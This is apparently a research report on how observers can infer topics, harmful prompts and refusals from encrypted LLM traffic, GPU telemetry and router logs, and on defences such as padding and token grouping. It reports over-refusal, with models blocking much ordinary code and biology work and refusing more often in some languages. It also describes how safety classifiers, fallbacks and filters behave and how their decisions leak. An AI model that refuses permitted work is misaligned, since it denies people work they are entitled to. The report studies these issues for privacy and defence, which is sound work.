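Refusal rates vary widely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives rates of 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% for three open models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Toxic prompts had already been removed, so the rate on unfiltered traffic could be higher. Refusals were much rarer in *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical questions, where GPT-4o refused 0.44%, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

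The table shows the precision at three refusal rates, treating each balanced accuracy from the Qwen runs as both the sensitivity and the specificity:

| Share of requests refused | Balanced accuracy 0.955 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2.3% | 33% | 10% | 4% |
| 4.3% | 49% | 17% | 8% |

Even in the best case, about half of the alarms are false. The specificity is also very uncertain. If half of the 44 prompts in the best run were ordinary, only 22 could have raised a false alarm. Even zero false alarms in 22 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 13%. On a real service, brief correct answers would cause more false alarms.

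### Adversarial requests in encrypted traffic

The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues includes "adversarial requests" among its six types of prompt, so it offers some evidence about harmful prompts. The researchers wrote ten prompts of each type and sent each prompt to ten open models, using 100 separate sessions per model, for 60,000 interactions in total. The models were small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. For each model, they trained a classifier on replies to 48 prompts and tested it on replies to the other 12.

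The classifiers caught 71% of the adversarial requests, and 66% of the interactions that they labelled adversarial really were. (The paper reports these figures for a category called C6 without defining the label, but adversarial requests come sixth in its list, and its comments on C2 and C3 match the order of the list.)

This precision depends on an unrealistic mix in which one interaction in six is adversarial. Together, the two figures imply that the classifiers wrongly labelled about 7% of the other interactions as adversarial. If only 1 interaction in 1,000 were adversarial, about 1% of the classifiers' alarms would be correct.

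The category's 10,000 interactions also repeat only ten prompts, too few to represent harmful requests in general. The other five types are summarization, code, mathematics, logic puzzles and technical explanations, so the test has no category for sensitive but harmless questions, such as how a poison works in a detective novel. Even without such questions, the classifiers labelled 12% of technical explanations as adversarial.

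The benchmark also does not record whether the models refused. If most did, the classifiers may have recognised the refusals rather than the requests. At least one of the ten models, Qwen3-14B-Base, is a base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, so it may seldom have refused.

The classifiers were much better at identifying the model than the type of prompt. Their accuracy was 95.7% with ten models to choose from and 92.2% with twenty. (The abstract gives 97.7% for models and 76.7% for prompt types, but the detailed results give 95.7% and 67.4%.) This could matter for safety if a service sends sensitive requests to a different model, because an observer might notice the switch. But much of the signal came from how each system divided its replies into messages, so models might be harder to distinguish if a provider ran them all on the same software. Adding instructions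 around the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded the traffic of teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including fixing bugs, analysing contracts and answering clinical questions. With all the agents' traffic, a classifier identified the kind of task with about 85% balanced accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. With one agent's traffic, the figure was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team communicated. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on one style of communication and tested it on the other. None of the ten kinds of task was harmful, so these results are weak evidence about whether an observer could spot an agent planning a cyberattack.

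### Harmful prompts in GPU telemetry

Telemetry, the measurements that a machine records about its own activity, gives a much clearer signal. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPU telemetry to identify harmful prompts sent to mixture-of-experts models, according to *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026).

While the model reads a prompt, RouteScan counts the GPU threads working on each expert, which closely tracks the number of tokens that the expert received. It converts the counts into shares, so that a long prompt doesn't look different just because it is long. If four experts receive 6, 2, 2 and 0 tokens, their shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. RouteScan also measures how evenly the work is spread, using

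effective number of experts = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each expert's share. Here the result is about 2.6, because three experts are active but one does most of the work. A simple linear classifier combines the shares and these summary measures from every layer into a risk score.

Lv and colleagues tested four open models on two types of GPU. They trained the classifier on several published collections of harmful prompts and tested it on a collection left out of training. The AUROC ranged from 0.92 to above 0.99, and accuracy averaged about 91.5% across the 32 combinations of model, GPU and test collection. The classifier also detected most disguised harmful requests.

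The researchers paired each harmful prompt with a harmless version, made by replacing the dangerous words and keeping the rest of the sentence. This controls well for style, since the classifier can't rely on harmful prompts being blunter or longer. But it may have learned to recognise dangerous words instead of dangerous intentions, in which case a historian's question about bombs could look much like a request to build one. Half of the test prompts were harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 were, about 1% of the alarms from a detector with 91.5% sensitivity and specificity would be correct.

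RouteScan is a tool for auditors, and the provider gives them a separate record for each request, so the observer in this study isn't really an outsider. Ding and colleagues showed that a co-tenant with access to GPU performance counters could make similar measurements, but nobody appears to have tested whether these could detect harmful prompts on a busy server.

Lv and colleagues want regulators to be able to check for misuse without reading anyone's prompts, so they also tested what else the telemetry reveals. They tried to reconstruct synthetic medical prompts and recovered no exact names, dates or diagnoses. A classifier could weakly distinguish prompts about cancer from others, with an AUROC of 0.75 on unfamiliar scenarios. But Ding and colleagues could name the illness in nearly every short record when they knew the template, so an auditor who knew which form a clinic used might learn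 far more than one who had to reconstruct a whole prompt.

### Longer refusals weaken the signal

Duration gives away a refusal only if the refusal is short, and newer models often explain themselves. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed its training. The older method taught a model either to comply or to refuse. The newer one scores each reply on safety and on helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

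reward = helpfulness × safety

A one-line refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little reward in training, and the model learns to add reasons and safer suggestions. In the paper's fireworks examples, the older model o3 refuses in eight words, while GPT-5 takes about 160 words to decline, explain and offer other help. GPT-5's refusal would therefore take about as long to generate as many ordinary answers do.

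In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found the same trend across companies. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and the small Llama 3.1 model gave none in 77%, which fits the large gap in duration that Song and colleagues measured for Llama. Across all 16 models, only 23% of refusals gave no reason, and 39% offered a safer alternative. Neither group reports how much longer this made the replies, so the effect on a timing detector is unknown.

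An observer may still be able to recognise a refusal from the way its wording affects packet sizes, but that wording changes too. Li and colleagues found that more than 90% of refusals from early-2024 OpenAI and Anthropic models included an apology, compared with 0% to 4% for early-2026 models. An observer who had trained a classifier on the old apologies would have to train a new one.

On some subjects, models rarely refuse, so an outsider has few refusals to detect. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports that models asked about challenged books mostly add warnings and qualifications and seldom refuse. Even users may not know that an answer has been restricted. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) criticises safe completions because they can limit what people learn without disclosure.

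But some refusals are getting shorter. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 returns no text when it stops a request under its cybersecurity rules.

### Topic, harm and refusal are different things

Only topic detection has good evidence from commercial services, including McDonald and Bar Or's work on questions about money laundering. The best results for detecting harmful requests depend on the provider's own telemetry, and the best results for detecting refusals come from a few runs of offloaded models.

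An outsider who knows that a prompt was harmful still can't be sure that the model refused it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, models fully complied with 17% of harmful prompts and partly complied with another 4%. They refused 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law.

A refusal is even weaker evidence of harm. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 77% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 77 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the refused requests are harmful. An observer who detected every refusal and assumed each refused request was harmful would be wrong about 93% of the time. Whether a model refuses also depends partly on chance. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) found in the logs of 15 models that the same model sometimes refuses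 and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts.

### Who is hurt by a wrong inference?

Some harmless users are much more likely than others to have a request refused. In *GMP* (2026), a test of content moderation, one model refused 92% of the samples in a task and another refused 58%. Someone who uses such a model to sort abusive posts would look to an observer like someone who keeps asking it to write them.

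Programmers also risk being mistaken for hackers. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which asks models to simulate software, games and other environments, Claude Fable 5.1 declined 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games. Cybersecurity classifiers appear to have blocked most of the declined items, and an observer who took these refusals as evidence of hacking would mostly have identified people working on code.

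Refusals can also depend on the language of the prompt. Of the 16 medical questions that GPT-4o refused in *HealMed*, 14 were in Swahili or Zulu, two of the nine languages tested. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a detector of refusals could single out patients for the language they speak.

The harm depends on what else the observer knows. A co-tenant who sees activity on a neighbouring GPU may not know whose it is, while an employer or internet provider can connect an alarm to a named person. Lv and colleagues propose an arrangement in which a regulator would see a risk score but not the prompt. This protects the user's privacy, but if a novelist's question about poison received a high score, the regulator couldn't read the question and see that it was harmless.

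## Does safety monitoring add signals of its own?

A safety monitor can change when a reply starts, how the service divides it into messages, where it ends and which model writes it. The user who sent the request often learns of these changes from an error or a notice, but a third party, such as a network observer, would have to infer them from message sizes and timing. No published study appears to have measured how well a third party can detect a monitor's decisions, so that risk is an inference from how monitors work.

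### Checks before the reply starts

The delay a monitor adds to a reply varies widely. Khatri and colleagues cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for separate guard models, while their own probe took less than 1 millisecond. Generating a reply typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

A delay that is the same for every request reveals at most that the service has a filter. An observer can learn more when the delay depends on the filter's decision. If a prompt filter blocks a request after 100 milliseconds, the service can send a short notice immediately, without running the main model. A request that passes also waits 100 milliseconds, but the model then has to read the prompt and write the reply, so the exchange takes longer.

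Some services save money by running an expensive check only on doubtful requests. According to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reads the model's activations on every request and passes anything it flags to a second check. Suppose that the probe takes 1 millisecond and flags 2% of requests, and that the second check takes 300 milliseconds. The average delay is

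1 + 0.02 × 300 = 7 milliseconds

compared with 301 if both checks ran on everything. But flagged requests now wait 300 milliseconds longer than the rest, including harmless ones that the second check clears. An observer who could measure this would learn that the probe had flagged the request, not that the request was harmful. One measurement would rarely be enough, since queues and long prompts can cause delays of similar size. If the reply started while the second check was still running, it would not start late at all.

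### Checks during the reply

Microsoft and Amazon both let customers choose whether a filter checks text before or after the user receives it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* covers OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, and Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* covers Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies.

| Service and mode | How text arrives | If the filter finds a problem |
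|---|---|---|
| Azure, default | In chunks, after checking | The user gets an error instead of the chunk |
| Azure, asynchronous | Token by token, before checking | The stream stops, within about 1,000 characters of the problem |
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | In chunks, after checking | The filter acts before the user receives the chunk |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | In chunks, before checking | The filter blocks later chunks |

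In the default modes, the service holds text back until the filter has checked it. For agents on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, or about a dozen English tokens. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, for a gateway that passes requests to models, uses 50 tokens as its example. At that setting, a 600-token reply would go through the filter in 12 chunks. Developers can see the chunks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* responds to complaints that Azure replies arrive slowly "and in big chunks", and repeats users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter.

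If each chunk travels as one message, holding text back has the same effect as token grouping. The default modes should then leak less through message sizes than Azure's asynchronous mode, although neither company's guide mentions this. A deployer who switches to asynchronous filtering for speed may lose some privacy as well as some safety.

The benefit isn't guaranteed. In the Whisper Leak experiment, McDonald and Bar Or estimated about one token per message for models on Microsoft's cloud, which doesn't fit with large chunks. They may have used the asynchronous filter, or the service may send each checked chunk as a burst of small messages. A deployer would have to inspect the traffic to find out.

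In Azure's asynchronous mode, the service also sends textless messages that report how much of the reply the filter has checked. It sends them whether the reply passes or fails, so their presence doesn't reveal a block. The filter can stop a reply late, after the user has received text that the default mode would have held back. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter checks characters 65 to 1,056 together, finds protected material and ends the stream. At four characters and 20 milliseconds per token, 1,000 characters take about five seconds to generate.

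### What a block leaves behind

API users usually get an explicit label when a filter blocks content. On Azure, a blocked prompt returns an error with status code 400. If the filter stops a reply partway through, the status code is 200, which normally means success, and the reply ends with the reason "content_filter". Anthropic also returns a normal response, with the stop reason "refusal" and a field that names the policy area, according to its *Refusals and fallback* page. The model's own refusals can have the same stop reason, so developers need the policy field to distinguish them from the filter's blocks.

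Encryption hides these labels from a network observer, who can still see that the reply was short or that it stopped. If the service uses one fixed block notice, its encrypted size will also be constant, whereas a model words its own refusals differently from one request to the next. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) sent their own requests and could tell from outside whether a monitor had blocked a request or the model had refused it.

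Even an observer who recognised a block would not know how serious the request was. Microsoft's *Content filtering* says that customers can set different severity levels for prompts, replies and each category of content, so the same question may be allowed in one application and blocked in another. Some monitors produce no block to observe. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode in which the filter evaluates content without blocking it.

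Billing can also reveal safety monitoring. Microsoft charges for evaluating a blocked prompt and for any tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it didn't charge for input if a classifier blocked the request before any output. It later began charging for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, but not in other categories such as cybersecurity. Whether a blocked request costs anything therefore depends partly on its subject. An itemised record might show this, but it would be hard to infer from a monthly total.

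### Requests that go to another model

Routing a flagged request to another model can produce a longer-lasting signal than blocking it, because the other model writes the reply and may keep replying for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on its replies to copy its abilities). When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and said it occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

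Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback. But two days after the launch, WinBuzzer (2026) reported that the company had apologised for altering replies to suspected distillation requests without notice. Researchers had objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. Anthropic made these fallbacks visible, though WinBuzzer noted that visible safeguards may be easier to probe.

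By autumn 2026, Opus 5 was answering the flagged biology and chemistry requests, and Opus 4.8 was answering the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

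Developers who use the programming interface have to turn on fallbacks themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes what the service then returns. If the classifier blocks a request before any output, the stream starts with the fallback model's reply. If it blocks partway through, the service keeps the partial text and the fallback model continues from there. Later turns go straight to the fallback model without a marker in the reply, but the usage record still shows which model answered. If an application runs several agents, only the one that triggered the classifier switches to the fallback model.

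A network observer can't read any of these notices, but might see a longer wait, since a second model has to read the prompt, and then a reply that arrives at a different rhythm. Pouryousef and colleagues could often identify a model from its traffic, but nobody appears to have tested whether this works for Fable and Opus. A switch that lasts for the whole conversation would at least give the observer many replies to examine.

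A fallback is also weak evidence that the user asked for something dangerous. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, including for everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. So most biology fallbacks under the old classifier were for requests that Anthropic later decided to allow.

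The classifiers also read files, search results and the model's memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Anthropic says it is working to also use "account trust signals" for Opus 5, which has its own fallbacks. If it does, an observer who saw a switch would have to consider who the user was as well as what they might have asked.

### What a router's choices reveal to someone who reads the logs

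The clearest risk comes from people who can see which model answered but can't read the conversation. Chen studied this in October 2026, using routers that choose between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one to save money. These routers aren't safety monitors, but they also choose a model based on what the user wrote.

Chen first surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six could record each request's time, caller and model without storing any of the text, and two of them, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, did so by default. Every member of an OpenRouter organisation could see which models the others used, when, and at what cost. LiteLLM never deleted its spending logs by default. An employer could therefore promise not to store conversations and still keep a record of every routing decision.

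The main experiment ran about 1.7 million real chatbot requests through two open cost-saving routers, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001. The requests came from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Chen set each router so that half of the non-sensitive requests went to the stronger model. Since sensitive requests may be longer or shorter than others, and logs often show length anyway, the study compared requests of similar length:

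gap = share of sensitive requests sent to the stronger model − share of similar-length other requests sent there

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A negative number means that sensitive requests reached the stronger model less often.

| Topic | RouteLLM | RouteLLM, repeated prompts removed | notdiamond-0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | −33 | −31 | −15 |
| Harassment | −32 | −19 | −28 |
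| Self-harm | −24 | −19 | −10 |
| Violence | +7 | Not reported | −5 |
| Sexual content | +10 | Not reported | −5 |

The middle column matters because public chat logs contain many copies of the same prompts. Of the harassment requests Chen set aside to confirm the early findings, 61% repeated a prompt from the earlier data. Without the repeats, RouteLLM's gaps shrank but remained substantial. For notdiamond-0001, the self-harm gap fell to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

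Most of this difference in treatment did little to improve the answers. On exam questions about medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law, the routers' gaps were 13 to 42 points. A perfect router, with advance information on where the stronger model would do better, would have had gaps of only 1 to 11 points.

One routing decision still reveals little about a request. RouteLLM sent 19% of medical requests to the stronger model, compared with 50% of non-sensitive ones. About 3.3% of the WildChat requests were medical, so a request sent to the weaker model has only about a 5% chance of being medical. For harassment, the router's choice added almost nothing to what the request's length already revealed.

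### From single requests to people

Chen also tested whether routing decisions from multiple requests could identify people who often asked medical questions. The test compared users whose requests were at least 20% medical with users who had made no medical requests. The number of a user's first 20 requests that RouteLLM sent to the stronger model, used alone, gave an AUROC of 0.71, below the target of 0.75 that Chen had set in advance. Length alone gave 0.54.

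The test left out everyone who asked medical questions only occasionally, which made it easier than real life in one respect. It also depended on labels from a language model, and only about 70% of the requests labelled medical were medical according to the reference labels. Those came from another AI model rather than a person, so Chen treats all the medical results as exploratory.

Increasing the number of routing decisions from 20 to 50 raised the AUROC only from 0.71 to 0.74. If routing depended only on the topic of each request, the figures should have been 0.83 and 0.90. They were probably lower because people's ordinary requests differ too. Someone who mostly asks simple questions may be sent to the weaker model as often as someone who asks about their health.

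Showing only totals instead of individual records would not help much. In a related test, the full log gave an AUROC of 0.74 and the count alone gave 0.72. A finance department that sees how many requests each employee sent to each model therefore has most of the available signal.

The third router in the study sorts requests by subject. When Chen treated its "health" label as the logged decision, the AUROC after 20 requests was 0.92. This figure is probably too high, because the same labels helped select which requests the language model judged. Still, it suggests that the signal is much stronger when a router selects for the sensitive topic directly, as a safety router does.

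### Can the choice be hidden?

Chen's most successful defence, per-category parity, sends the same fraction of each topic's requests to the stronger model. Suppose 100 medical and 900 other requests have similar lengths, and the router sends 20 of the medical ones and 480 of the others to the stronger model. That is half of all the requests, so parity would send half of each group, or 50 medical requests and 450 others, choosing the ones the router scored highest in each group.

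With accurate topic labels, the defence reduced RouteLLM's medical gap from 33 points to almost zero. On RouterBench, a collection of test questions with recorded answers and prices, it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and reduced the cost by 2% to 4%. RouteLLM had little accuracy to lose, since it did worse on these questions than random routing with the same budget. But the defence also worked for notdiamond-0001, which did better than random routing.

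The labels are the weak point, because the medical gap was still 15 points when a lightweight classifier replaced accurate labels. Even accurate labels reduced the AUROC for identifying people who often ask medical questions only from 0.72 to 0.60. The remaining signal may come from medical questions the labels missed, or these people's other requests may also differ from most people's.

Simpler defences did worse:

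- Treating all sensitive topics as one group left large gaps, because the router favoured some topics and disfavoured others.
- Keeping the same model throughout each conversation reduced the AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.69.
- Keeping each user's share of the stronger model close to half left frequent medical askers clustered at the lower limit.
- Forcing an exact half hid the total after an even number of requests, but the order of the choices still gave an AUROC of 0.73. It also sacrificed most of the benefit that the router expected from its choices.

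Parity can't simply be applied to safety routing. A cost-saving router can send more medical questions to the stronger model at little extra expense, but Fable 5's classifiers exist to keep certain requests away from Fable 5. If they caught 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, parity would mean either sending 95% of all other requests to Opus too, or letting most of the attack requests through to Fable 5.

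## Which defences hide network traffic, and what do they cost?

A network observer can see only the size, arrival time and number of the encrypted messages. Most defences hide only one or two of these.

### What each defence does to a 200-token reply

Suppose a service streams a 200-token reply over 4 seconds, sending one token per message every 20 milliseconds. Each message contains 40 bytes of formatting, 22 bytes of encryption overhead and a token that averages 4.5 bytes. The reply totals 200 × 66.5 = 13,300 bytes, ignoring the headers that lower network layers add.

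| Defence | Total bytes | Longest extra delay | What the observer still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,300 | None | Every token's length and arrival time |
| Random padding, 0 to 40 bytes per message | 17,300 | None | Number and timing of messages, rough total length |
| Fixed-size padding, 32 bytes for each token | 18,800 | None | Number and timing of messages |
| Token grouping, five per message | 3,380 | 0.08 seconds | Length and timing of each group |
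| Dummy packets, one or two per real message | 26,600–39,900 | None | Real and fake messages mixed together |
| Constant rate, one 94-byte message every 25 milliseconds for 15 seconds | 56,400 | 1 second | That someone sent a request |
| No streaming | 962 | 4 seconds | Total length and total time |

Random padding hides individual token lengths well. In a sample stream from Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, the token " southern" comes with 2 random characters and " a" with 29, so the longer token travels in the shorter message. But the variation in padding averages out over a whole reply. In the example, padding adds 4,000 bytes, give or take about 170. An observer who subtracts 4,000 can estimate the text's total length of 900 bytes to within about 20%. Fixed-size padding avoids this weakness if every message holds the same number of tokens.

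Token grouping sends several tokens together, so an observer sees only their combined length. If a service sends a 200-token response in groups of five, the observer gets 40 sums instead of 200 lengths. A sum of 20 bytes would fit 3,876 different sequences of five token lengths. Grouping also saves bytes because the service sends the formatting once per group, but the first token in each group has to wait for the other four.

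Dummy packets are fake messages that the user's software discards. They blur both sizes and timing without holding up the real text.

With constant-rate sending, the service sends equal-sized messages on a fixed schedule and fills the empty ones with meaningless data. It must keep sending after the reply ends, or the duration would reveal the reply's length. Without streaming, the observer sees only one size and one delay per reply, but *Time Will Tell* used those two measurements to guess the language of a translation.

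Most of these defences would do little to hide a short refusal. With padding, a 20-token refusal produces 20 messages, while a 200-token reply produces 200. Grouping tokens reduces these counts to four and 40. Without streaming, the refusal is a single message of 152 bytes and the longer reply is one of 962. In the table, only the constant-rate schedule makes the two replies look the same. The tests described below all concern topics or known questions, so they don't show how well any defence hides refusals.

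### Why services don't send at a constant rate

Researchers who study how to hide which websites people visit have tried constant-rate sending for years. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) reports that one such scheme, BuFLO, uses more than 100% extra bandwidth. The paper also describes a re-examination of nine supposedly more efficient defences, most of which failed to give the promised protection against newer classifiers.

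NetShaper, a system that reshapes traffic at regular intervals, offers a compromise with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. For any two sufficiently similar streams of traffic, A and B, and any pattern the observer might see,

P(pattern | A) ≤ e^ε × P(pattern | B) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy but use more bandwidth or add more delay. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, any pattern is at most about 11% more likely under one stream than under the other.

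McDonald and Bar Or prefer dummy packets to constant timing for chat services because dummy packets don't delay tokens. They consider bandwidth a less serious constraint for providers than delay or computing power.

### Three defences against Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or tested padding, grouping and dummy packets against their detector of questions about money laundering:

| Defence | Host of GPT-4o mini | Kind of test | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
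|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | Live traffic | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | OpenAI | Simulation | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | OpenAI | Simulation | 98.1% | 93.3% |

All three scores are still far above the roughly 46% expected from guessing. But McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for this comparison because it was highly vulnerable and resistant to the defences. For the simulations, they merged neighbouring messages in recorded traffic or inserted fake ones.

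Grouping helped most of the other models far more, and McDonald and Bar Or conclude that groups of five or more tokens remove most of the risk for the models they tested. This makes sense if their classifiers relied mainly on the sequence of individual token lengths, since adding lengths together destroys most of that sequence. They don't know why GPT-4o mini was different. Its answers to the target questions may have had a distinctive overall length, which grouping preserves, but they did not test this.

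Results from services that already grouped tokens are less encouraging than the simulations. Alibaba's models and Claude 3 Haiku grouped about four to six tokens per message, yet the detector scored above 90% on them. A provider therefore can't assume that grouping five tokens is enough and has to measure the effect on its own traffic.

Dummy packets reduced the score of a classifier that used only message sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek R1 on Microsoft's cloud, but made no real difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Scores based only on timing fell by at most 8 points. The dummy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

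### Why a small drop might be enough

Padding lowered AUPRC only modestly, but McDonald and Bar Or judged that padded traffic would "likely no longer present a practical risk" under current techniques. Their results for unpadded models suggest a reason for this judgement, though they don't report how precise the detector would be on padded traffic if the topic were rare.

In the original data, the detector's AUPRC for Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini was 93.4% without padding, close to the later score with padding. At a projected ratio of 10,000 to one, its precision for that model was only 1.5% at 20% recall and 0.4% at 50% recall. For all 17 models with an AUPRC above 97%, precision was 100% at 20% recall. A drop of a few points in AUPRC can therefore leave a detector with mostly false alarms when the topic is rare.

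However, these projections depend on small numbers of false alarms. If the test contained about 2,343 unrelated questions, as the reported figures imply, a precision of 1.5% corresponds to three false alarms and 0.4% to about 30. Chance could easily explain a difference between zero and three, but not between zero and 30. If padded traffic behaves similarly, padding probably defeats an observer who wants to find half of all conversations on a rare topic. There is much weaker evidence that it defeats one who is content to find a few.

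### Speculative decoding makes padding harder

Padding every token to the same length isn't enough to hide questions when a model uses speculative decoding, because the number of tokens per message can still reveal them. When Wei and colleagues tested this padding at a temperature of 0.3, their classifier recognised about 40% to 50% of known questions with LADE and about 80% with BiLD, compared with 2% for guessing.

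They then padded whole messages. The table shows accuracy on the 50 known questions at a temperature of 0.8, with the increase in the size of the token text in brackets:

| System | No padding | Up to 6 random bytes | Up to 48 random bytes | Fixed 1,024 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65.6% | 25.6% (1.5×) | 3.6% (5.1×) | 3.2% (230×) |
| BiLD | 49.2% | 26.8% (1.7×) | 4.8% (6.3×) | 2% (230×) |
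| REST | 100% | 90.4% (1.9×) | 27.2% (8.2×) | 2% (230×) |

Random padding of up to 48 bytes worked almost as well as fixed-size padding for two of the systems. It was much less effective for REST, whose patterns are more regular.

These overheads overstate the increase in traffic because they are measured against only the text of the tokens. In the 200-token example, formatting and encryption take up 62 of the 66.5 bytes in an average message. Adding up to 48 random bytes to each message would increase the total by about 36%, compared with five to eight times when only the text is counted. Fixed messages with 1,024 bytes of text would multiply the total by about 16, to 217,000 bytes. One user would hardly notice that on a fast connection, but a provider sending a billion such replies a day would carry about 204 extra terabytes daily.

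Wei and colleagues also tried sending the tokens from several steps together. With 20 steps per message, the attack's accuracy fell to as little as 9% for LADE and 11% for BiLD, but no lower than 52% for REST. If each step took 20 milliseconds, the text would appear in bursts 0.4 seconds apart. They also proposed, but did not test, spreading the tokens from each step over several evenly timed messages and holding any excess for later, which would delay some of the text.

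Other patterns can also remain visible when a service hides only message sizes. Pouryousef and colleagues removed all packet-size measurements from their classifier of prompt types, and its accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 59.0%. Removing timing instead reduced it to 60.1%. For teams of agents, a classifier without size information still identified which of ten kinds of task was under way, with 54% to 59% balanced accuracy. The researchers conclude that a defence has to reshape the whole traffic pattern, though they tested no network defence.

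Changing the model's temperature adds less overhead. In one test, it reduced a classifier's accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to between 75.0% and 88.8%, depending on the temperature. But the classifier had learned from traffic at a fixed temperature, so an observer who trained on varied temperatures might do better.

### Defences that cover only half the route

NetEcho's creators, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed the defences that applications actually used. They sorted the applications into seven scenarios and considered only the first fully defended:

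| Application | Defence in the survey |
|---|---|
| Chatbots run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Grouping, and padding to a fixed size |
| Chatbots run by companies such as DeepSeek | None |
| DeepSeek's programming interface | One to three tokens per message |
| Programming interfaces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | About two tokens per message |
| Other developers' chatbots built on those three interfaces | Grouping, but only as far as the developer's server |
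| Chatbots built on a padded service, such as Cloudflare's | Padding, but only as far as the developer's server |
| Programming interfaces of self-hosted engines, such as vLLM | A varying number of tokens per message |

The two chatbots with partial protection have the same problem. A reply travels from the model's provider to the developer's server and then to the user. The developer's server decrypts the provider's messages, discards any padding and often sends the tokens on one at a time. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi sees only the traffic between that server and the user, which the provider's defence doesn't protect. Zhang and colleagues found no support for padding in popular tools for building chatbots, including Next.js and FastChat.

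They also argue that adding a padding field to a standard message format can break existing software, but Cloudflare reported that its padding field required no changes to customers' code. OpenAI has since added a padding field to its format, which many other providers copy, so compatibility should now be less of a problem.

The survey, published in October 2025, names Cloudflare as the only company known to pad API replies, but McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI had already added padding in August. OpenAI's padding doesn't protect traffic between a developer's server and the user, though.

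Zhang and colleagues also simulated stronger defences. Padding reduced topic recognition to the level possible from the grouping of tokens alone. That level is no better than guessing for GPT-4o, but it is 54% to 73% for DeepSeek and 61% to 78% for vLLM with speculative decoding. They simulated padding as removing all information about length, which random padding doesn't quite do.

Zhang and colleagues inserted copies of real messages at random as dummy packets. Adding up to 20% more messages reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 2 points on average, which they describe as a minimal effect. Adding one dummy packet for every real one reduced accuracy to between 12% and 39%. In one case, accuracy fell from 94% to 24% as the share of dummies rose from 20% to 50%. Such an abrupt drop may partly reflect how the classifier learned, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

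NetEcho's negative assessment of current defences and the more reassuring one of Whisper Leak can both be right, because only the Whisper Leak observer has to find a rare topic among thousands of ordinary conversations. Padding could therefore adequately protect someone using a general chatbot but not a patient using a specialised one, especially if the application's own server removes the padding.

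### Which companies have added defences?

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Cloudflare | Random text in a field called "p" |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Random text in a field called "obfuscation" |
| August 2025 | xAI | A fix of an unspecified kind |
| September 2025 | Mistral | A field called "p", with a similar effect |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | The same kind of field as OpenAI's, on Azure |

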